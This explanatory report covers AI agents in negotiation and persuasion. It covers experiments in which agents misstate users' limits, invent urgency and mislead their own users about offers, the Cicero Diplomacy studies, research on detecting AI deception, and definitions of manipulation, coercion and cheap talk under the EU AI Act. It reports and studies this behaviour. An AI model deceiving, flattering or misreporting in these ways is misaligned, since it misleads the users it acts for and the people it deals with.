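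Agents with a user also misdescribed that user more often, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of negotiations, up from 2.9%. One simulated user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. This is similar to the lie about the $75 limit, but it helped users little, since it was only weakly related to how much they earned.

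Other misconduct towards the counterparty, such as false statements about earlier offers or invented urgency, rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of negotiations. Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of negotiations, mostly by misreporting what the other side had offered. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. The rate of misleading users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct was associated with higher earnings, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure of the agents rather than a tactic.

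They also tried a passive user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings vanished, but agents still misled this user in 8.6% of negotiations. A user who only approves what the agent proposes may therefore be misled without earning more from being involved. The simulated user was a capable model, so some of the extra earnings may have come from a second negotiator's advice, and real users might give worse advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6% more as an agent when a copy of itself played the user.

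The counterparties in these games were models too, and people may react differently to a machine that bargains hard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In two experiments with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for someone than the same offer from a person. The experiments measured judgements of appropriateness rather than actual refusals, but Niszczota and Antoniou also cite experiments in which people demanded more from a model before accepting. If that holds outside the laboratory, a pushy agent could lose its owner deals that the owner would have closed in person.

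### When the parties will meet again

Suppose the reader's agent and the dealer trade by post every month. The dealer can describe each book honestly or hide its defects, and the agent can pay in full or invent a complaint to get a refund. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With the standard numbers, where the reader's payoff comes first:

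| | Dealer cooperates | Dealer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they trade only once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 1. If they expect to go on trading, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's past behaviour. The harshest such strategy, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side defects and then defect forever.

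Whether this threat works depends on how much the future counts. The discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight a party puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can stand for patience, for the chance that there will be a next round, or for both. Against a grim trigger player, cooperating in every round is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and defecting now is worth 5 today and 1 in every later round:

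5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A player who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the discounted losses add up to 2, the same as the gain.

A high enough discount factor δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium for any δ, since neither party gains by cooperating alone. Whether the parties cooperate or defect depends on what each expects of the other, and a conversation beforehand can change those expectations.

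### A partner without a memory

The threat of retaliation works only if the injured party remembers who cheated. Suppose the record of a betrayal reaches the agent's next round with probability m, and an agent that has lost it starts again as though nothing had happened. Cheating still gains the dealer 2 now, but the expected cost falls to m × 2δ / (1 − δ), so cooperation requires

m ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

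With δ = 0.8, a one-in-four chance of being remembered is enough to give the dealer a selfish reason to behave. If the agent's operator wipes its memory after every conversation, m is zero between conversations, and the dealer has no such reason, however patient they are. The same applies when the agent remembers the betrayal but can't recognize the dealer under a new account.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) say in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that researchers benefit from an agent's ability to finish a hostile negotiation and start the next one unaffected. This ability also leaves the agent more vulnerable to a counterparty looking for someone to cheat.

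Copying an AI agent can deter others from cheating it if the copies share a record of past dealings. A dealer who cheats one of a thousand such copies can lose the business of all of them, a much heavier penalty than any single customer could impose. Without a shared record, the dealer can try out tricks on one copy and use whatever works on the next. People who deal with an agent are also at risk, because its operator can withdraw it once it has a bad reputation and relaunch it under another name. The operator's own reputation gives people some protection, provided they know who the operator is.

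### How people treat cooperative machines

Before language models were widely used, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied whether people cooperate with AI as they do with each other in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants played one-off games for money, either with another person or with an AI agent that imitated human players' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI.

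The clearest difference came in a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. 75% of second players chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

Participants took advantage of the AI when they gained from doing so, and reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting machines. They do not seem to have been protecting themselves from a machine they thought would be selfish, because they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people, and the second player in the trust game already knew that the other had cooperated. They also did not seem set on beating the machine. In a game where defecting against a cooperative partner would have put them ahead of it but earned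 them fewer points than cooperating, they cooperated with the AI about as often as with people.

This attitude isn't universal. Those participants were in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated with AI as much as with humans and felt much the same about exploiting either.

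Talking to the AI can also change the result. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, well above the 35% required for grim trigger to sustain cooperation at those payoffs. Participants knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers reset it before each new game.

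| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |

The AI opened cooperatively in roughly 90% or more of games in every condition, so the differences between conditions came from the people. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person was almost always the first to defect. A single conversation prevented most of these breakdowns. A fourth group, who chatted with another person before every round, cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, although by the last three games the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can talk to an AI partner cooperate with it at least as much as with a human one.

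This is compatible with the 2021 results, which came from one-off games without communication. Here too, people often took advantage of a cooperative AI that they couldn't talk to. The experiment included no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people cooperate less with a machine than with another person when they can't communicate.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats mainly describes GPT-5.2 rather than the human participants, because it pools both partners' messages from the games with chat before every round, and people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages containing threats. GPT-5.2 often threatened retaliation but let the defection pass about half the time, which a person who noticed could exploit.

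*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models as simulated players, with both fixed and changing partners. None matched the human rate of cooperation in either setting.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines bargaining with repeated dilemmas. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. Before each turn they talk in private and promise each other support, but nothing enforces these promises, and all players reveal their moves at once. Only one player can win outright, but nobody gets far without allies, so every pair of players has mixed interests for most of the game.

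In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English. It combined a fairly small language model with a planning system that chose its moves. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Press reports described it as skilled at negotiation and trickery.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether communication contributed to Cicero's success at Diplomacy. They ran 24 games in which 69 human players faced Cicero, knowing that an AI was present, and Cicero won 20. Players entered their intended moves before any discussion, and the researchers counted a player as persuaded if the player then switched to a move that someone had suggested. Cicero's attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for attempts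 by other humans. When copies of Cicero played each other, being able to send messages barely affected their results, while the country they were assigned had a much larger effect.

By one measure, Cicero was also more honest than the human players. It broke a specific commitment in about 0.8% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases that the automatic detector flagged were real, and it missed vaguer betrayals such as false promises of alliance. But players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. They also judged each other poorly, correctly identifying only five lies among 2,276 messages between humans.

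People also reported lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to the players' belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. If so, the players were reasoning much as the dealer would about an agent without a memory.

Later work complicates the picture of an agent that plans well but talks badly. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. General-purpose models at first struggled to combine planning with talking. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 played Diplomacy markedly worse when it also had to negotiate. GPT-5's results against the business students suggest that this weakness didn't last, at least in two-party talks. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the part of Cicero's planning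 system that estimates how good a move is for each player to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

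## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A shopping assistant could sell our reader a sponsored novel by showing her a good chapter, flattering her, lying about the book's length, or threatening to close her account if she leaves without buying. She may end up with the same book each time, so we can't tell from her payoff which method the assistant used.

Persuasion, the widest term, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, so a lie or a threat can persuade. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that B. J. Fogg, who named the study of persuasive technology, excluded deception and coercion by definition. The undisputed central case is rational persuasion, in which one party gives the other reasons and evidence to assess for herself. If the reader likes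 the sample chapter and buys the novel because of it, the assistant has persuaded her rationally, even though the shop earns more from that title.

Some kinds of influence are neither rational persuasion, manipulation nor coercion. A graphic warning about smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives little evidence of how they look on other days. Neither is rational persuasion, but few people would call either manipulative. Both examples come from Robert Noggle's survey of the philosophical debate, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026).

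### What makes influence manipulative?

In ordinary speech, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement) all count as manipulation. Noggle groups theories of what these have in common into a few families, each of which fits some familiar case poorly.

According to one family of accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal advert that made people buy cola without thinking would be a clear example, if such adverts worked as well as is popularly believed. But a guilt trip doesn't bypass reason, since its target thinks about whether to give in. If we broaden the account to cover every non-rational influence, it also counts the smoking warning as manipulation. Massimo Renzo's recent version treats manipulation as interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. We then have to decide whether the reasons that matter are the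 ones she has, the ones she thinks she has, or the moral ones.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The idea fits a bookshop with undisclosed sponsors well. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample, because the parent can see both the influence and the aim behind it.

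In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulation is a form of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. Iago, for example, does all of this to Othello. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. Nagging is a problem for the account too, because a parent who gives in may have no false beliefs and just want some peace. Defenders also disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the manipulator.

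Other philosophers explain manipulation in terms of pressure. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Refusing would have an unpleasant consequence, but not one serious enough to make this coercion. The account explains nagging well, but doesn't cover a salesman who quietly draws a customer's attention away from a defect. Most of its defenders accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

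In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why we use one word for them. In 2025 Noggle suggested that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, since the tricked person adopts a faulty belief or emotion and the pressured person gives in against her own better judgement. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. A usable definition is influence that gets round or exploits a person's judgement. Its boundaries are vague, which fits the concept if Cohen is right that manipulation is itself vague.

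### Four dimensions for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues use four dimensions to describe how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers meaning it to: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for viewing time may gain by drawing someone into a long video series that they then feel they have to finish. Such an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The system may never discover the behaviour that would increase its reward, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text.

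A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and choosing that comparison is difficult, partly for political reasons. If a news recommender shifts someone's opinions, we could compare her with a person who saw random articles, a rival's recommendations, or no recommendations. People's opinions change anyway, often for the better. We also can't object to all influence, because a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe.

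Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. But some influence seems to fit neither category. A parent nagged by a teenager knows about the influence and doesn't welcome it, but the teenager has hardly coerced anyone. The four dimensions are more useful as a checklist of what to measure than as a definition of manipulation.

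### Deception

On the standard philosophical view, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Ward, Everitt and colleagues turned this into a definition for AI agents that refers only to behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a sender S deceives a receiver T about a proposition φ (phi) if:

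1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention each get a behavioural test. Write D for the decision T makes, and D(φ) for the decision T would make after observing that φ is true. Then T believes φ if

D = D(φ) and D ≠ D(not φ)

In words, T acts as though φ were true and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false. S intends to cause D if D is what gave S sufficient reason to choose its policy π over an alternative π′. To check, we suppose that D will happen whatever S does, and see whether S would now be content to switch:

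S's payoff from π′ ≥ S's payoff from π, with D held fixed

Their example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9. The defender knows whether it is strong, but the attacker doesn't, and the attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 if it escapes attack, plus 1 if it retreats when weak or stands its ground when strong. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender therefore stands its ground, because that earns it 2 and retreating would earn it only 1.

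All three conditions hold here. The attacker holds back, just as it would if it saw a strong defender, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The weak defender stands firm to prevent the attack, since it would rather retreat and earn 3 if the attacker were certain to hold back anyway. The defender also doesn't meet the behavioural test for believing that it is strong, because it stands firm whether it is strong or weak.

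This definition is wider than the standard view in one respect, because S need not have caused the false belief. Suppose the reader wrongly thinks a novel is short, and the assistant, whose records give the true length, sells it to her by praising the characters. That can count as deception even though the assistant never mentioned length. It helps to separate three things that people often run together:

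- Lying is asserting something that the speaker doesn't believe.
- Misleading with truths leaves the listener to draw a false conclusion. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.
- Withholding is leaving something out, and is often innocent. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, treats silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and omitting it in that context would leave the user with a false understanding.

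An assistant that recommends a novel to a reader who asked for something short conceals something if it doesn't mention that the novel is 900 pages long, but not if it leaves out the typeface. Honest mistakes, fiction and role play are not manipulation, deception or coercion.

An exact definition of deception is also useful in training. Sahbane and colleagues tried to prevent deception by removing the sender's influence on the receiver during training. In one game, the weak defender became honest. But in a second game, where the sender could earn a reward only by reporting a number to the receiver, the sender learned nothing, because the method blocked useful advice along with lies. When they instead checked each candidate policy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones, the sender was honest and still useful. The games were tiny, and the check had to go through every possible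 situation, which would soon become impractical in larger games.

### Coercion

Coercion changes a person's options by threat. In the first bookshop table, the sponsored novel was worth 3 to the reader and leaving was worth 4. Suppose the assistant threatens to delete the eBooks she already owns if she leaves, which lowers the value of leaving to −10. She now buys the sponsored novel, and her judgement is sound, because buying is the better option given the threat. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which perverts the way she reaches decisions.

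Deception, by contrast, would have kept the value of leaving at 4 but made her think it was lower. An empty threat does the same, so it is also deceptive. A discount is not a threat, because it improves one option without worsening the other. Very mild threats, such as a friend's threat to sulk, border on the pressure that Faden and colleagues describe.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over people who depend on it if it hides results to suit its own objectives. Unless there is a threat, "withholding" seems a better word than "coercion", because the hidden options still exist and the user would take them if she knew about them.

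### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

Several of these definitions mention intention, which suggests an argument that talk of manipulative AI is a confusion:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
2. Only something with mental states, such as wishes and beliefs, can have intentions.
3. AI systems have no mental states.
4. Therefore AI systems can't manipulate anyone, although people can use them to do so.

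The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Whether AI systems have mental states is a large question, and most replies leave it alone.

One reply is that intention, in the sense that matters here, doesn't require mental states. Hal Ashton, whose definitions Carroll and colleagues review, drew on criminal law to propose that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this definition, an assistant intends to sell a sponsored title if it could have recommended others, predicts which message will sell the sponsored one, and gains from the sale. It is hard to show that a language model foresees anything, because nobody can simply read off its goals or its model of the world. We can partly get around this by changing the situation and observing how the assistant responds. If its messages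 change in whatever way keeps sponsored sales up, planning is a better explanation than accident.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why a single transcript isn't enough to establish deception. Suppose a machine flips one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it will say that it is going to trade and keep quiet about it. This looks like deceit, but the machine didn't choose the combination for its effect on anybody. Shkolnikov therefore compares two kinds of false report. A model that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by confessing. If the model favours falsehoods mainly when it gains from them, the advantage of misleading probably contributes to its choice. In experiments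 on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour involved no such mechanism, but in other cases found direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for deceiving.

Another option is to drop intention from the definition, as the survey *AI Deception* (2025) does. It defines deception as signals from a system that lead the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. This definition is easy to apply, but it handles accidents poorly. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that tries random actions during training and happens, once, to do something covert and harmful. A definition that counts this as manipulation seems too lax.

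The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a middle position. Klenk rejects the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, and holds that a manipulator influences people carelessly, without regard to whether the method shows them any reasons. An assistant whose training rewarded only sales fits this description closely, because it would have earned the same reward whether it made a sale with a good argument or a guilt trip. Noggle points out that Klenk's view still requires a certain mindset, so it helps with AI only if we define carelessness by behaviour too.

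The behavioural reply seems the best of these for agents with mixed interests, because it separates the coin-flipping machine from the assistant whose behaviour depends on the money, but it leaves open where the goal came from. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote, and argues that deceptive behaviour in a new setting doesn't show that the model invented the strategy. Who invented it matters for deciding whom to blame, but matters less to the user, who is misled either way. Carroll and colleagues argue that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

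### Four cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on borderline cases. Here are four from the bookshop:

- **One-sided facts.** The assistant makes fifteen true points in favour of the sponsored novel and none against it.
- **A helpful nudge.** It puts the best-suited title at the top of the list because readers tend to pick whatever comes first, and doesn't mention this.
- **A disclosed sponsor.** It tells the reader that the publisher is paying, then describes the novel so vividly that she buys it anyway.
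- **Enjoyable flattery.** It tells her that only someone with her taste could appreciate the book, and she likes hearing it.

| | One-sided facts | Helpful nudge | Disclosed sponsor | Enjoyable flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | no | yes, if she picks without thinking | no | no |
| Hidden influence | if she doesn't know about the selection | yes | no, as to who pays | if she misses its purpose |
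| Trickery | if she gets a distorted picture | no | only if the pitch distorts | if the praise is insincere |
| Pressure | no | no | no | if refusing feels rude |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | if a false belief sways her | no | no, if the pitch is accurate | if she believes false praise and it sways her |
| Coercion | no | no | no | no |
| Dimensions of Carroll and colleagues | incentive and intent; often covert, sometimes harmful | intent and covertness, no harm | incentive and intent, less covert | incentive and intent, partly covert |

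Whether one-sided facts mislead depends mostly on what the reader expects. A judge who hears a barrister make fifteen points for a client isn't misled, because she knows someone else will make the points against. But someone reading an AI assistant's answer may assume it is balanced, and an assistant that gives only one side exploits that assumption, even if every sentence is true. This report later discusses experiments that measure how much such selection changes people's opinions, and models of evidence disclosure that show when a wary receiver can correct for it.

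Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify choosing it for its effect. Noggle makes this point in reply to people who defend nudges by saying that something has to come first in a list. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The bookshop nudge is still mildly manipulative by the working definition, though it benefits the reader. If she had asked the shop to put the best match first, nothing would be covert and the objection would mostly disappear.

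Disclosing the sponsor tells the reader who is paying, but she may still not know that the assistant chose its description because similar wording had worked on readers like her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much a person must know before influence stops being covert. The pitch looks like honest salesmanship if it is accurate and she can take the sponsorship into account. The shopping experiments bear on whether a label leads people to do that.

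Flattery is harder to judge. A customer's enjoyment of a compliment doesn't make it acceptable, since she may enjoy it without agreeing to let it influence which books she buys. The compliment also gives her no reason to think that the novel is good. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), models instructed to lead users towards worse decisions used flattery along with reassurance and anxiety. One drew an admiring parallel with a user's father before talking the user out of reporting misconduct at work. The users were also language models, so the study is evidence of what models try but offers little evidence of what works on people. A sincere compliment to a customer who would have bought the book anyway seems harmless, but flattery becomes manipulative when it sways a decision that should have been based on reasons.

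### Conflicting interests don't settle the kind of influence

It is tempting to assume that agents manipulate people when interests conflict and reason with them when interests agree. All four combinations are possible:

| | Honest persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | an assistant without sponsors explains why a novel would suit the reader | a health assistant exaggerates the danger of skipping a pill so that the patient takes it |
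| Conflicting goals | the reader's agent shows the dealer a genuine rival offer of $90 | the agent invents a limit of $75 |

In the earlier haggling example, the genuine offer and the invented limit both cost the dealer money, but only the invented limit does so by distorting the dealer's judgement.

Some definitions of manipulation include a conflict of interest. Anne Barnhill, for example, says that manipulation typically makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are not in their interest, which makes the health assistant at best an atypical case. But Noggle describes someone who manipulates a friend to stop them from returning to an abusive partner. The tactic may be justified, yet most of us would think it better to achieve the same thing without manipulation. That judgment makes sense only if whether a tactic is manipulative is a separate question from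 whether it harms the person.

An agent that gains when a user chooses badly has a motive to mislead that an agent with shared goals lacks. Perfect alignment with the user's goals would remove that motive, but a well-meaning agent would still have a motive to manipulate the user if it found manipulation quicker than explanation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

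- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- the distortion causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

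The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also call for a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and the harm. They draw on several of the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques include hidden images, and manipulative techniques include those that exploit cognitive biases. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an operator can't use people's awareness of a technique as a defence.

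Because the rule includes the words "or the effect", a provider can break it without meaning to manipulate anyone. The word "purposefully" slightly suggests that intention does matter. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as covering techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or objectively aim to, and is less sure about merely incidental effects. False statements that a model produces by mistake fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about them.

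The main limit on the ban is that it covers only significant harm. An unsuitable novel is not a significant harm, so none of the four bookshop cases would normally break the ban. The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion, including transparent and accurate emotional appeals. A booking assistant that costs travellers $500 each is a harder case, because the guidelines take account of financial loss, scale and the vulnerability of the people affected. Practices that the ban does not cover may still break other EU law, such as the Digital Services Act's rule against deceptive or manipulative design on online platforms.

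The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

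The EU revised the Act in 2026. Parliament approved the changes in June, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval later that month. The changes delay some other requirements and extend the restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A further set of rules may cover milder cases. In November, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a draft that would blacklist ten manipulative online designs.

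## Advice from a biased adviser when talk is free

A person who knows that her adviser gains from her decision can still learn something from the advice. How much she can learn depends on how far apart their interests are. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out this relation for cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. Most of what a shopping assistant writes to a customer is cheap talk, unless the customer can check it or someone will punish the shop for lying.

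### The model

Suppose our reader wants to start a collection of books on Roman history and asks the shop's assistant how much to spend. The assistant knows the catalogue and her tastes, so it can work out the best amount for her, which could be anything from $0 to $100. If she spends less than that, she misses books she would have enjoyed, and if she spends more, she buys books she won't read. The shop would like her to spend $12 more than the best amount, but no more, because a customer who feels cheated won't come back.

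In the model, the best sum is the state x, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100. The sender knows x. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The sender writes a message, and the receiver reads it and chooses an action y, which here is the sum she spends. Each party's loss is the squared distance between y and what that party wanted:

receiver's loss = (y − x)²

sender's loss = (y − x − b)²

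In the bookshop, both parties know that the bias b is 0.12. The message appears in neither formula, so it matters only by affecting what the receiver does.

Communication is possible because both parties want the action y to be higher when the state x is higher. If the sender wanted the same action whatever the state, it would always send the message most likely to bring about that action, and the receiver would learn nothing, as Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*. For example, a traveller who knows that a booking assistant always wants to sell the more expensive flight learns nothing from its recommendation.

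### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the assistant always reports x, the best sum for the reader to spend, and she spends what it reports. When x is $40, the shop would like her to spend $52, so the assistant does better by saying $52. If she expects this and subtracts $12, the assistant does better by saying $64.

Changing the wording doesn't help, because if any code let the reader work out x exactly, an assistant that knew the best sum was $40 could send the message that stands for $52. So full honesty is not an equilibrium for any b above 0.

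Vague messages can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the assistant can say only "a little" or "a lot", a false "a lot" may raise the reader's spending well above what the shop wants.

### How the intervals get longer

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this vague form. The sender divides the range of x into intervals and in effect reports only which one x lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.

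The intervals have endpoints t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, t_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. A receiver who learns only that x lies in a given interval does best to choose the midpoint, because that is the average value of x in the interval and so minimises her expected squared loss.

Now take a sender whose x lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals. It must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the upper one, so would senders with x slightly below the boundary, and they would switch. Its ideal action, which is b above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Write L_j for the length of the lower interval and L_{j+1} for the length of the upper one. The lower midpoint is L_j / 2 below the boundary and the upper one is L_{j+1} / 2 above it, so

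L_j / 2 + b = L_{j+1} / 2 − b

L_{j+1} = L_j + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so advice is more precise at the low end, where the sender has less reason to misreport.

The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals,

N × L₁ + 4b × (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = N × L₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The first interval must have a positive length, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. Solving for N gives the largest possible number of intervals:

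N* = −½ + ½ √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one interval is left, and the message conveys no information.

### A bias of 0.12

For the bookshop, the expression under the root is 17.67, so N* is 1.60 rounded up to 2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48) / 2 = 0.26, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The reader spends $13 if the assistant says "a little" and $63 if it says "a lot".

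At the boundary, the best sum is $26 and the shop would like $38, which is $25 from both $13 and $63. If the best sum is $20, the shop would like $32, which is closer to $13. If the best sum is $30, the shop would like $42, which is closer to $63. So the assistant has no reason to send the wrong message in either case.

When x is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L, choosing the midpoint gives an expected loss of L² / 12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also L, gives

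receiver's expected loss = (0.26³ + 0.74³) / 12 ≈ 0.035

Without any information, she would spend $50 and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Two vague messages from an adviser with a known bias remove more than half of her expected loss. In dollars, her typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from about $29 to about $19.

The sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b². For the assistant, that total is about 0.050. If the assistant could tell the truth and be believed, its loss would fall to b², or 0.014, and the reader's would fall to zero. The shop would therefore gain if it could commit to honesty, as in the first bookshop table.

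### When nobody listens

In another equilibrium, the assistant's messages convey no information. If the reader ignores the assistant and always spends $50, the assistant gains nothing by choosing one message over another, so it may as well write at random, and she is then right to ignore it. This "babbling" equilibrium exists for every b. Sobel points out that this includes the case where the two parties' interests are identical, so communication can break down without any conflict.

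In general there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to N*. One reason to expect the one with the most intervals is that, in this model, both parties prefer it if they compare the equilibria before the sender learns x. Sobel also describes a test, from work with Ying Chen and Navin Kartik, that an equilibrium fails if the sender with the lowest x would rather prove what x is. When x is 0, our shop would like the reader to spend $12. Babbling leads her to spend $50, and she would spend nothing if the assistant could prove that x is 0. Nothing is closer to $12 than $50 is, so babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because she spends $13, which the assistant prefers to nothing.

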